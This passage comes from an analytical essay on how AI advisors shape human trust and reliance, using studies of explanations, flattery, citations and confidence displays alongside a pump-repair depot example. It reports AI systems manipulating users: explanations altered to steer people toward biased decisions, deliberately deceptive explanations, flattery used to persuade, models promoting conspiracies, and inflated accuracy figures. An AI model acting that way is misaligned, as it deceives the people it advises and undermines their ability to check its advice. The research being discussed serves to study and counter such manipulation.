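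*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) measured something close to this in doctors. Twenty doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from a list of symptoms, with a simulated AI's advice. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The simulation decided separately for each patient whether the AI would be right, so a doctor's trust after the last patient did not help predict whether the next diagnosis would be right, beyond what the AI's general record and stated confidence already showed. Some of the gap may still come from differences between doctors, since those who knew less may have both trusted the AI more and been worse at spotting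 its mistakes.

Explanations can exploit a different shortcut. A person who writes a fluent, detailed justification usually knows something about the subject, so readers take fluency and detail as signs of knowledge. A language model can fluently justify a wrong answer as easily as a right one, which makes these signs much less informative. This may be why explanations in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues seemed to raise reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The effect can also wear off. When Srinivasan and Thomason showed explanations for every recommendation that contradicted a person's first answer, distrustful people in one group rejected right advice more often than they did without explanations. The researchers suspect that people had seen too many misleading explanations and stopped trusting them.

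Flattery influences people's opinion of the advisor. Someone who hears that their first idea was excellent has a reason to think well of the advisor, and may check the next recommendation less carefully. The advisor loses nothing by agreeing, and the goodwill this builds matters only later, when the two disagree. The preference data described earlier show that people often choose the more agreeable of two answers, though choosing an answer is not the same as acting on it. In one experiment on people's ability to check advice, flattery was the most successful strategy.

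The timing of an advisor's mistakes can change what people think of it. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either as military security risks or as harmful to children on social media. For most participants, the AI flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, and the mistake was either serious or minor. A control group saw no mistakes.

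Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. The average was 2.72 after a serious mistake at the end, compared with 3.35 after a minor one. The researchers attribute the low score to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight. An early mistake also leaves the AI time to recover. One participant went from thinking it was a bad tool to finding it "surprisingly really good".

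The effect was mostly confined to the military images, where a serious final mistake lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake. No differences between the social media groups were statistically significant. With serious and minor mistakes combined, trust was only 0.1 points lower after a mistake at the end than after one at the beginning. The study had about 23 people in each of its 16 groups and measured trust, not reliance. Even so, a vendor who arranged a demonstration so that the advisor's one bad mistake came early could gain some trust without improving the advisor. This gain would fail the accuracy test too, because the advisor's accuracy is the same in either order.

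### One technique, two purposes

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the same method to push people towards better decisions and towards biased ones. Each participant made yes/no judgements on one of four tasks. An AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature counted for or against that recommendation. In the task about a person's income, the features included age, occupation and working hours.

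Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and explanations in 15 cases each. They trained a small neural network for each task on these records to predict what a person would decide. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. Li and Yin then used them to find explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision, without access to the AI that had made the recommendation. The scores in these explanations still had to support that recommendation overall, but they no longer described how the AI had reached it.

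About 1,200 new participants saw one of two standard kinds of explanation or an altered one. The target decision in the benign arm was the best estimate from a method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's, while in the other arm it was a decision biased against particular groups.

| Task | AI right | Benign arm, compared with standard explanations | Harmful arm, compared with standard explanations |
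|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person's income above $50,000? | 76% | More accurate decisions | Less equal treatment of women and men |
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 62% | More accurate decisions | Less equal treatment of black and white defendants |
| Is a text biased? | 79% | More accurate decisions | Less equal treatment of texts from the political left and right |
| Is a text toxic? | 86% | No detectable difference | Less equal treatment by the race of the people targeted (only marginally significant) |

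Li and Yin suggest that the benign arm made no difference on toxic texts because people were already right more than 80% of the time. The harmful arm did not worsen every measure of fairness in every task. In the income and reoffending tasks, for instance, the clear change was in how often people wrongly answered "yes" for each group.

Participants in both arms rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the standard ones, and trusted the AI about as much. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The evidence is indirect because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, but an advisor's users are in the same position. The technique also needed little data. The records for the toxic texts came from 42 people, and a company with a popular advisor collects far more in a day. Li and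 Yin therefore argue that records of how people respond to AI should be kept secure.

Under most accounts of manipulation that count the harmful arm as manipulative, the benign arm is manipulative too. Both arms gave people a false belief about why the AI had made its recommendation, hid this from them, and used whatever scores would have the intended effect. Yet the benign arm might pass the accuracy test, because it was meant to make people follow the AI where it was probably right and override it where it was probably wrong, as a good explanation would. A reviewer who looked only at the results would approve it without learning that people made better decisions because they believed invented reasons.

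### Influence that works against a bias

Advisors can also try to counteract people's biases. Srinivasan and Thomason did this by adapting the AI's advice to the person's current trust. When a participant's last trust rating was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its recommendation. When it was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong (a "counter-explanation"). They tested this on doctors (20 per condition) and on university graduates answering school science questions (30 per condition). Some of the graduates had an overconfident AI.

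The table shows the changes compared with no intervention, for the moments when trust was low or high. The ranges cover the three settings.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | 13–31% less rejection of right advice | 10–23% less acceptance of wrong advice |
| Both errors added together | 9–38% less | 19–36% less |
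| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% better | 8–20% better |

Explaining the advice to distrustful people produced the largest reduction, 38%. The combined figures for both errors matter most. If the researchers count each error as a share of the right or wrong recommendations, as their figures for the doctors suggest, the two errors add up to 100% minus discrimination, so a fall in the sum means that discrimination improved. Adding explanations at every disagreement, whatever the person's trust, worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

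A forced pause also helped. In one of the science groups, trusting participants saw the AI's recommendation with a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait 10 seconds before deciding. They made fewer reliance errors and more accurate decisions. For distrustful participants, the researchers delayed the recommendation by 10 seconds and displayed a message that the AI was thinking, but this had little effect. A pause may help people who would otherwise accept the advice without thinking, but it gives people who distrust the AI no new reason to believe it.

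These groups were small, and the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants learned the right answer after every question and reported their trust each time, so the AI always had a rating to base its interventions on. Predictions of trust from people's behaviour matched the ratings only moderately, and were worst when trust was very low or very high, which is when the AI is supposed to intervene.

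High trust is also not always a mistake. The depot's original advisor, with its single confidence figure, is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, and the technicians cannot tell which ones. Suppose a technician trusts it completely and always follows it, and counter-explanations then lead the technician to override a random fifth of its recommendations in these disagreements. Of these 76 overrides, about 48 would replace a right answer with a wrong one and 28 would do the reverse, so the depot would lose 20 correct diagnoses per thousand pumps. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing people's trust with the advisor's real quality instead of using fixed thresholds.

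### Whether countering a bias is manipulation

If a 10-second wait changes a person's decision, it does so without giving them any new information or argument, so it could count as manipulation on the broad account of non-rational influence. The same worry applies to nudges, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed as a way to improve people's choices without removing any options.

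Defenders of such measures can say that a good nudge makes people more responsive to reasons. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, but not if it is open and helps to correct one. Nutrition labels encourage shoppers to slow down and think, whereas placing healthy food at eye level works on people who never notice the arrangement. The forced pause resembles the label because people can't miss it and can use the time to look for evidence on either side.

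The adaptive explanations are less clear-cut. Each gives the person something to think about, but the AI presents the case for its advice to a doubtful user and the case against it to a trusting one, and neither would know why unless told. Srinivasan and Thomason say that they do not mean to manipulate anyone, and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Disclosure may also help decide whether hard cases count as manipulation, but each user would still hear only part of the argument.

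Another common defence, that designers cannot avoid influencing people, does not justify picking a false figure for the sake of its effect. Whether or not the depot shows a figure, its choice will affect how often technicians follow the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

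Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that the influence is as unavoidable as defenders of nudges claim. Researchers have to work hard to find wordings that reliably change people's choices, and many equivalent wordings give about the same results. Some effects also shrink with experience. For example, people tend to overvalue things because they own them, but experienced traders do this less. Koralus also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But if nudges don't work, they also pose little threat to autonomy.

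Koralus's main objection is about autonomy. People will increasingly need AI to cope with complicated choices, and if it steers them towards whatever its designers think best, their priorities will be less and less their own, which Koralus calls a kind of "autocomplete for life". Such steering also reduces the variety of things people try, and so what they can learn from each other's mistakes. One depot with a misguided display loses some pumps, but if every depot in the country uses the same display, nobody has a different result to compare it with.

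Helpful steering also makes people depend on the designer's judgement. A designer had to decide that a trust rating above 8 calls for doubt and one below 5 calls for encouragement. Srinivasan and Thomason counted accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad, but they note that a company selling an AI to clinicians might worry more about accepted wrong advice, since it could be liable. The company could then set the system to sow doubt more often than is good for patients, and describe this as correcting a bias. Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that influence with a good aim can still use manipulative means, and that people who routinely rely on it may lose some of their ability to judge for themselves.

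A person can also want this kind of help. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be supporting her autonomy overall, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. At the depot, a technician who knows they get careless after lunch might ask the advisor to make them wait before accepting anything in the afternoon. The pause would then serve the technician's own judgement, which makes it much easier to defend than the same pause at a manager's request.

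Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, offer a useful standard for cases where nobody has asked. They argue that people can govern themselves while trusting others, as long as their trust responds to evidence that the other person does not deserve it. A trustworthy adviser takes some responsibility for this by pointing out the most relevant evidence against trusting them. Counter-explanations do something like this by showing how the AI's own recommendation could be wrong. An explanation that only supports the recommendation does not, even when it corrects excessive distrust. Flattery does the opposite if it makes people less inclined to look for such evidence.

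The alternative to steering people is to teach them to judge the advice themselves. Koralus proposes AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, to help people examine their own reasoning. Before showing its recommendation, the depot's advisor might ask which reading would change the technician's mind, or what a mechanical fault would sound like in this model. Li and Yin also recommend educating people about AI explanations before they use them. Koralus argues for this approach but does not test it in an experiment, and simpler kinds of teaching have not always worked. Li, Yang and colleagues gave users of an overconfident AI warnings and practice, but these did not improve the users' results overall.

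Klenk is also cautious because governments may find it easier to educate the public than to regulate the companies that manipulate it. Teaching also takes time that a technician with forty pumps waiting may not have, and whoever chooses the questions still has some influence over the answers. Teaching helps only with systematic errors. The original advisor's errors look random to the technicians, so they could be taught only its record.

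## Testing whether the person can check the advice

A technician who knows nothing about an advisor's errors can still check a particular recommendation, for example by testing the motor before opening the pump. A false confidence figure or a persuasive tone is less likely to sway someone who can check the advice. So for any influence on reliance, it makes sense to ask whether people can check the advice and whether the influence makes them more or less likely to do so.

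A person might check the answer itself, the reasons given for it, the advisor's record, or the advisor's aims. Some of these checks take much more effort than others.

| What to check | How a technician could do it | Cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Test the motor, or open the pump | Minutes to half a day for each pump | Someone with the skill and equipment; on some questions, nobody until much later |
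| The reasons | See whether the readings behind the advice are real and support it | A few minutes if the advisor gives specific readings, otherwise much more | Someone who knows enough to spot a gap |
| The record | Count how often the advisor has been right | Little for each pump, but it takes many pumps with known faults | Whoever sees the outcomes, so usually an organisation |
| The aims | Find out what the developers rewarded the advisor for | High, since it requires training records and contracts | The developers, an auditor or a regulator |

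Testing a pump shows whether the advice about it is right, but is not always worth the time. Suppose a test can show for certain whether a fault is electrical, and opening the wrong side wastes half a day (four hours). When a technician and the original advisor disagree, the advisor is wrong in 140 of 380 cases, so following its advice without testing wastes 88 minutes on average. The test is worth doing if it takes less time than that. When they agree, both are wrong on 60 of 620 pumps, so the average waste is 23 minutes and the test has to be quicker than that to be worth doing.

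One person can rarely establish an advisor's record alone. Over 20 pumps, an advisor that is right 80% of the time will typically make four mistakes. But an advisor that is right 90% of the time would make at least four in about 13% of such runs, so a technician would have only weak evidence against the displayed 90%. Over 200 pumps, the first advisor will typically make 40 mistakes, and the second would almost never make that many. The depot could therefore expose the false figure in a few weeks by pooling its repairs.

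### Learning the record from experience

People can also form an impression of an advisor as they use it. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments mainly to test how well this works. In each, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in their answers. They then discussed five questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things.

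In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time in some groups, half the time in others and never in the rest. In the fifth, it argued against the person's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched. Some groups learned the right answer after every conversation and others got no feedback.

| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
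|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One the person was least sure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One the person was least sure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (203 students) | Yes | The right answer the person was surest of | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | The right answer the person was surest of | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor (140 people) | Yes | One the person was fairly sure of | 90% | 55% | – |
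| 4, human advisor (123 people) | Yes | One the person was fairly sure of | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied on the advisor more if it had been right, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people preferred the advisor that was always wrong.

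Feedback also had limits. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the advisor fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still sided with it on the fifth question. They were very unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance.

In the third experiment, the fifth piece of advice was always false, so the 67% who followed the previously reliable advisor gave up a right answer, on questions where people had been 95% confident on average. The advisor's good record made them more vulnerable to this error. Following an advisor that had been right four times out of four was not foolish given what they knew, but a record shows only how often an advisor is right, so they could not use it to detect that this advice was wrong.

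Half of the participants in that experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed right answer, instead of having a conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Conversation was far more persuasive overall (42% against 17%), but Jones and colleagues found no reliable evidence on their main measure that it helped people tell good advisors from bad ones.

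In the fourth experiment, some of the advisors were other participants, and the AI was GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human advisors in 65%. The AI had this advantage from the first conversation, before anyone could know its record, and reliance on it hardly rose as it proved reliable. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and falls only when they see errors. A good record helped the AI but not the human advisors, perhaps because they explained even right answers badly. The human advisors were not experts and had to argue against their own initial answer about half the time, so the comparison does not show that people would prefer an AI to a doctor.

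### Whether the truth is easier to defend

People might be able to manage without feedback if false advice were harder to argue for, because they would notice contradictions and gaps and become warier of an advisor that kept producing them. Jones and colleagues found only a weak effect of this kind. They pooled the disagreements in which an advisor's record didn't help predict whether it was right this time. In these conversations, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

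The advantage grew with people's confidence, from about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident in their first answer to 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Someone who knows a little physics can notice a flaw in a bad argument about physics, but people mostly ask for advice about things they are unsure of. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In the fourth experiment, human advisors did much better with true claims than false ones on the fifth question (65% against 33%), while the AI's gap was smaller and only marginally significant (78% against 63%). A fluent advisor can apparently make up for much of the weakness of a false position.

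People who resisted false claims did not always come to rely less on the advisor that made them. Without feedback, participants were less likely to accept the bad advisor's early claims, yet in the fifth conversation they relied on it as much as before. They seem to have trusted their own judgement about the question without using it to judge the advisor.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The truth had some advantage, since arguing against the theory produced more of the large belief changes. Instructing the misleading model to give only accurate information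 made it much less effective. This protection comes from the advisor's design, so it doesn't require people to detect anything.

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the advisors' tactics in 3,563 conversations, after comparing its labels with those of human raters. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. When an AI advisor flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that the person would be persuaded were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the person had begun the conversation. This does not prove that flattery works, because an advisor may flatter people who already seem persuadable. The researchers also did not measure whether flattered people checked the advice less. The older model flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, so an AI advisor does not have to use flattery.

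Participants were worst at judging the advisor's aims. In the first experiment, people who had met the always-wrong advisor rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They could tell that it was wrong but not whether its errors were deliberate. This matters because an honest advisor may make mistakes only on hard questions, while one with bad aims could be reliable until an error serves its purpose.

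People who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but the advisors persuaded them about as often as they persuaded others. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. However, the participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and in three of the experiments they were students at one American university.

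Motivated experts can learn much more when the outcome is clear. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in tournaments with AI teammates they chose from a pool of 16. The players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence figures, and then decided. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first, rising to 75% over the rounds. Depot technicians are in a similar position because every repair reveals the fault, but someone asking a chatbot about a contract clause may never learn whether the advice was good.

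### Cues that resemble a check

People who can't check the answer or the record have only what the advisor shows them. An explanation or citation seems to offer a way to check, and its presence may make people feel safer whether or not it helps them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

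| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

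Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, or roughly four judgements in a group this size. It raised acceptance of right answers by more, so participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as they did with every kind of explanation. The result is more worrying for participants who said they could not solve the problem. With the one-sided explanation, they judged 51% of answers correctly, which is about chance.

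Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful most often (83%). When they found the model's reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer in 87% of cases and were right in 56%. When they did not, they accepted it in 36% and were right in 67%. People who feel they have followed an argument may stop looking for mistakes in it.

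An advisor can do more damage if its explanations are deliberately false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI gave its verdict. About half of the verdicts were wrong. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

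Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be the reason, as with false news. Doing well on a test of careful thinking gave people no detectable protection. People who thought they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

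People did believe the false headline less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. Anyone can look for this kind of flaw without outside information, whereas checking whether the stated facts are true takes research. Even the researchers seem to have missed a factual error, though each had checked the explanations after instruction from a professional fact-checker. One of their sample trivia items treats it as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, and labels as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange, its actual colour.

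Citations are supposed to make an answer easy to check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links that the system had found for other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones.

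Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. When people had checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than if it had no citations. Even a glance at the address may therefore remove the trust that a random citation adds. People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

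Later research found similar habits. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. They were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that when people saw an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts on some result pages, they clicked one of its cited sources in 1% of visits.

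Whether people check also seems to depend partly on temperament. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot and could consult other websites; 82 did so for every question and 63 for none. Adding links to an advisor's answers may therefore help people who would have checked anyway, while making everyone else more trusting.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

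Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, so describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. This would explain many disappointing experiments, since most explanations leave the person with as much work as before. Suppose the advisor writes that "the pattern of symptoms strongly suggests a motor fault". The technician can only believe this or not. If it writes instead that the resistance between two terminals should be about 4 ohms in a healthy motor of this type, and that the log shows 400, the technician can check this with a meter in two minutes.

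When advice is wrong, a specific and checkable reason for it will often fail the check, so giving such a reason also lowers reliance on wrong advice in a way that a fluent paragraph cannot. But this works only if people carry out the check. Fok and Weld also point out that many tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation can let a patient verify a prediction that a tumour will return within five years.

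The trivia tournaments offer some support. Gor and colleagues report that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted that the AI was right, but players were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Of the leading features, only pointing to evidence predicted both the AI's correctness and the players' choices. These are correlations, since nobody assigned explanations to questions at random.

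A second advisor can also serve as a check if its errors differ from those of the first. The players did well to follow two AI systems that agreed on an answer. But agreement from one system could also reinforce the players' mistakes. When one system shared their wrong answer and the other had the right one, players failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

Arguments for and against an answer are easy to provide and show a reader where to look for a mistake. In the exam study, people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, participants who said they already knew the answer judged correctly less often with the arguments than with no explanation (62% against 80%). That group was small, but the arguments may have distracted people who could check for themselves.

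Sources can also help people check an answer. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Placement may matter, since *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people engage more with sources if the relevant material appears within the answer, for instance behind a button that expands it. It also warns that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one. A quoted passage beside the claim lets the reader see whether it supports the claim, but the reader must still open the source to check that the quotation is real.

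Since people will not check everything, an advisor can also help by showing them where to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty on individual relations stated in an answer, people clicked links in 20% of cases when the AI was wrong and 12% when it was right. They searched the web in 34% of cases when it was wrong and 16% when it was right. Marking uncertainty on single words, or not at all, produced no significant difference in checking between wrong and right answers. Marking relations helped people direct more of their checking to the answers that needed it, which a forced pause on every recommendation cannot do.

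### Trust without personal checking

A patient with an honest specialist may be unable to check the reading of a scan or the reasons for it. The patient also doesn't know how often the doctor has been wrong and can only guess at the doctor's motives. The test therefore cannot require that each person be able to check the advice themselves.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, explain how trust can be justified in such cases. They draw on philosophers who distinguish trust, which involves beliefs about another person's motives and commitments, from confidence. A patient can have confidence in a doctor or hospital without knowing anyone's motives, because certification, professional norms and laws make good care likely. Such assurances should reduce the need for trust when people cannot judge the other side's motives and its interests may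 compete with theirs.

For AI, the argument requires evidence about both competence and alignment, meaning whether the system serves the user's values and interests. It also requires evidence about the developer. Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows their tastes, but its developers designed it to favour hotels and airlines that pay for access. It may be very good at booking holidays, so testing only its competence would not reveal the problem.

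They propose gathering evidence at three levels:

- **The design of the assistant**, including tests of how people interact with it and monitoring after release.
- **The practices of the developer**, because some risks appear only when many people use a system in ways that nobody foresaw.
- **Governance by third parties**, through rules and outside bodies that oversee developers on the public's behalf.

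Manzini and colleagues accept that documents about such measures are a signal of trustworthiness and not proof of it.

An audit of accuracy alone can miss manipulation. If an auditor tested the depot's advisor on a thousand pumps and confirmed that it was right on 80%, the technicians would have good evidence of its competence, but they would not know that the display was false or that the developers had chosen it to increase reliance. The auditor would also need to see the technicians' screen and the records of why the developers changed it. Somebody then has to check the auditor, who may depend on the developer for work. This problem also arises with hospitals, and the usual answer is to have several bodies with different interests, any of which can expose a failure.

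Watching a system of checks work may not be enough to give people justified confidence in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor missed an invalid course, and either the advisor or an AI assistant then caught the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. People who saw a mistake trusted the human advisor less, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it.

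People can rely on institutions instead of checking advice themselves, but this does not entitle an advisor to obstruct their checks. A doctor may advise on a scan that the patient cannot read. But a doctor who hides the scan from a colleague, or discourages a second opinion by saying that only anxious patients ask for one, takes away a check the patient could have made, which is wrong even if the diagnosis is right. It is similarly wrong for an advisor to invent a citation, which makes a claim appear to have a source, or to make the log of past errors hard to find.

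A false confidence figure can also do this by making a check look like a waste of time. If the display shows 90%, a technician who believes it will expect the advisor to be wrong in only 70 of every 340 disagreements. Following the advisor without testing then seems to waste 49 minutes on average, so an hour-long test does not look worthwhile. The actual average is 88 minutes. Per thousand pumps, testing in all 380 disagreements would take 380 hours, while following the advisor untested wastes 560. The depot would lose 180 hours because of the false figure, even though the same figure reduces mistakes among technicians who have no such test.

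Checking less is sometimes better. If the advisor really were right 90% of the time, the 49-minute figure would be correct and skipping the test would save time. This makes the search data hard to interpret. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of those who didn't click may already have had a good answer, others may have accepted a bad one, and the questions that produce an Overview may differ from the rest. To tell whether an advisor has discouraged useful checks, we need to know how often the skipped checks would have found an error.

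## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

The false 90% figure improves the technicians' diagnoses, but it also discourages them from running checks that would save time. Someone who has to approve or reject the display must weigh the better diagnoses against the lost time. The three tests do not always give the same verdict.

Six cases show why the tests disagree. Five are set at the depot, where technicians who see the true figure follow the original advisor half the time when they disagree with it. As long as they follow right and wrong advice equally often, each extra 10 points of reliance adds 10 correct diagnoses per thousand pumps. The sixth case is the simulated scouting robot that misleads people who tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of the influence.

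| Case | Would reliance fall if the advisor got worse? | Does it work without exploiting a mistake? | Can people check as well as before? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy figure (80%) | Yes, if the depot keeps it up to date | Yes | Yes | 750 of 1,000 |
| Inflated figure (90%) | Only if the figure moves with the advisor's record | No, unless it offsets a misreading | No | 780 |
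| Forced pause before accepting advice | Only if people notice errors while they wait | Yes | Yes, better | 740 to 764 |
| Warm tone | No | Depends on the tone it replaces | Probably | 765 |
| Advice given to be reversed | No | No | No | 62%, against 38% for honest advice |
| True but selected facts | No | No | Yes for each fact, no for the whole | 770 |

The results for the pause, the tone and the selected facts rest on invented numbers.

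### Why the tests conflict

The true figure passes every test, but technicians who see it get 750 pumps right, whereas they would get 800 right by always following the advisor. This can happen because a fair influence can be too weak. The depot could strengthen it by also showing technicians the advisor's record in past disagreements.

The tests give different results for the inflated figure when it rises and falls with the advisor's record. A display that always adds ten points passes the accuracy test but fails the checking test, because it makes worthwhile checks seem not worth doing.

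Suppose technicians have to wait two minutes before they can accept advice that contradicts their own diagnosis. Without the wait, they would follow 190 such recommendations per thousand pumps, 120 right and 70 wrong. If the wait only makes them doubt the advisor, and they return to their own diagnosis in a random fifth of these cases, they lose 24 right answers and avoid 14 wrong ones, which leaves 740 correct diagnoses. If they instead use the time to test the motor in the same fifth of cases, they keep the 24, catch the 14 and reach 764. The effect of the pause therefore depends on whether technicians can find evidence about the advice while they wait. The wait gives nobody a false belief in either case, but it would if the screen showed the word "thinking" while the software did nothing, because people would then believe a false reason for the delay.

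Now suppose that friendlier messages raise reliance from 50% to 65%, for right and wrong advice alike. Technicians then diagnose 765 pumps correctly, 15 more than before. If an update later cuts the advisor's accuracy to 60%, the messages stay just as friendly, and the extra reliance leads to 15 fewer correct diagnoses. The tone therefore fails the accuracy test. The bias test is harder to apply because every message has a tone. The friendly messages remove a source of error if the old ones were so curt that annoyed technicians dismissed them unread, but they add one if technicians take friendliness for competence.

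False advice given in the expectation that the person will reverse it fails all three tests, and the only argument for it is that it leads to better results. The distrustful person in the earlier example follows 30% of the robot's advice and reverses the rest, so honest advice leads to 62 wrong decisions over 100 sites and false advice leads to 38. But 24 of those 38 come from the 30 sites where the person believed the robot, and honest advice would have led to 6 wrong decisions there.

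A person can verify every fact an AI advisor shows and still be misled if the facts were selected to support its recommendation. Suppose the advisor takes 12 readings from each pump, and about 10 support its recommendation when it is right, but about 7 do when it is wrong. If the screen shows only three supporting readings, strong and weak cases look the same. A technician who checks those three with a meter will confirm them and become more confident, even when the advice is wrong. Some selection is necessary because nobody wants to read 12 numbers for each of forty pumps. To make weak recommendations recognizable, the screen could show the three most informative readings, whether or not they support the recommendation, or add how many of the 12 support it.

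### Rules for settling the conflict

One simple rule is that an influence is acceptable if people make better decisions with it. The depot's customers might well prefer this rule. It favours the inflated figure, the warm tone and even the robot's false advice. But the verdict depends on what the influence is compared with. The inflated figure leads to 30 more correct diagnoses than the true one, but 20 fewer than always following the advisor. The verdict also depends on when the outcomes are counted, as the warm tone shows. And the rule adds up gains and losses that may belong to different people. The inflated figure prevents 72 mistakes and causes 42. If each decision concerned a different patient, the 42 patients misdiagnosed because of a false number could reasonably object.

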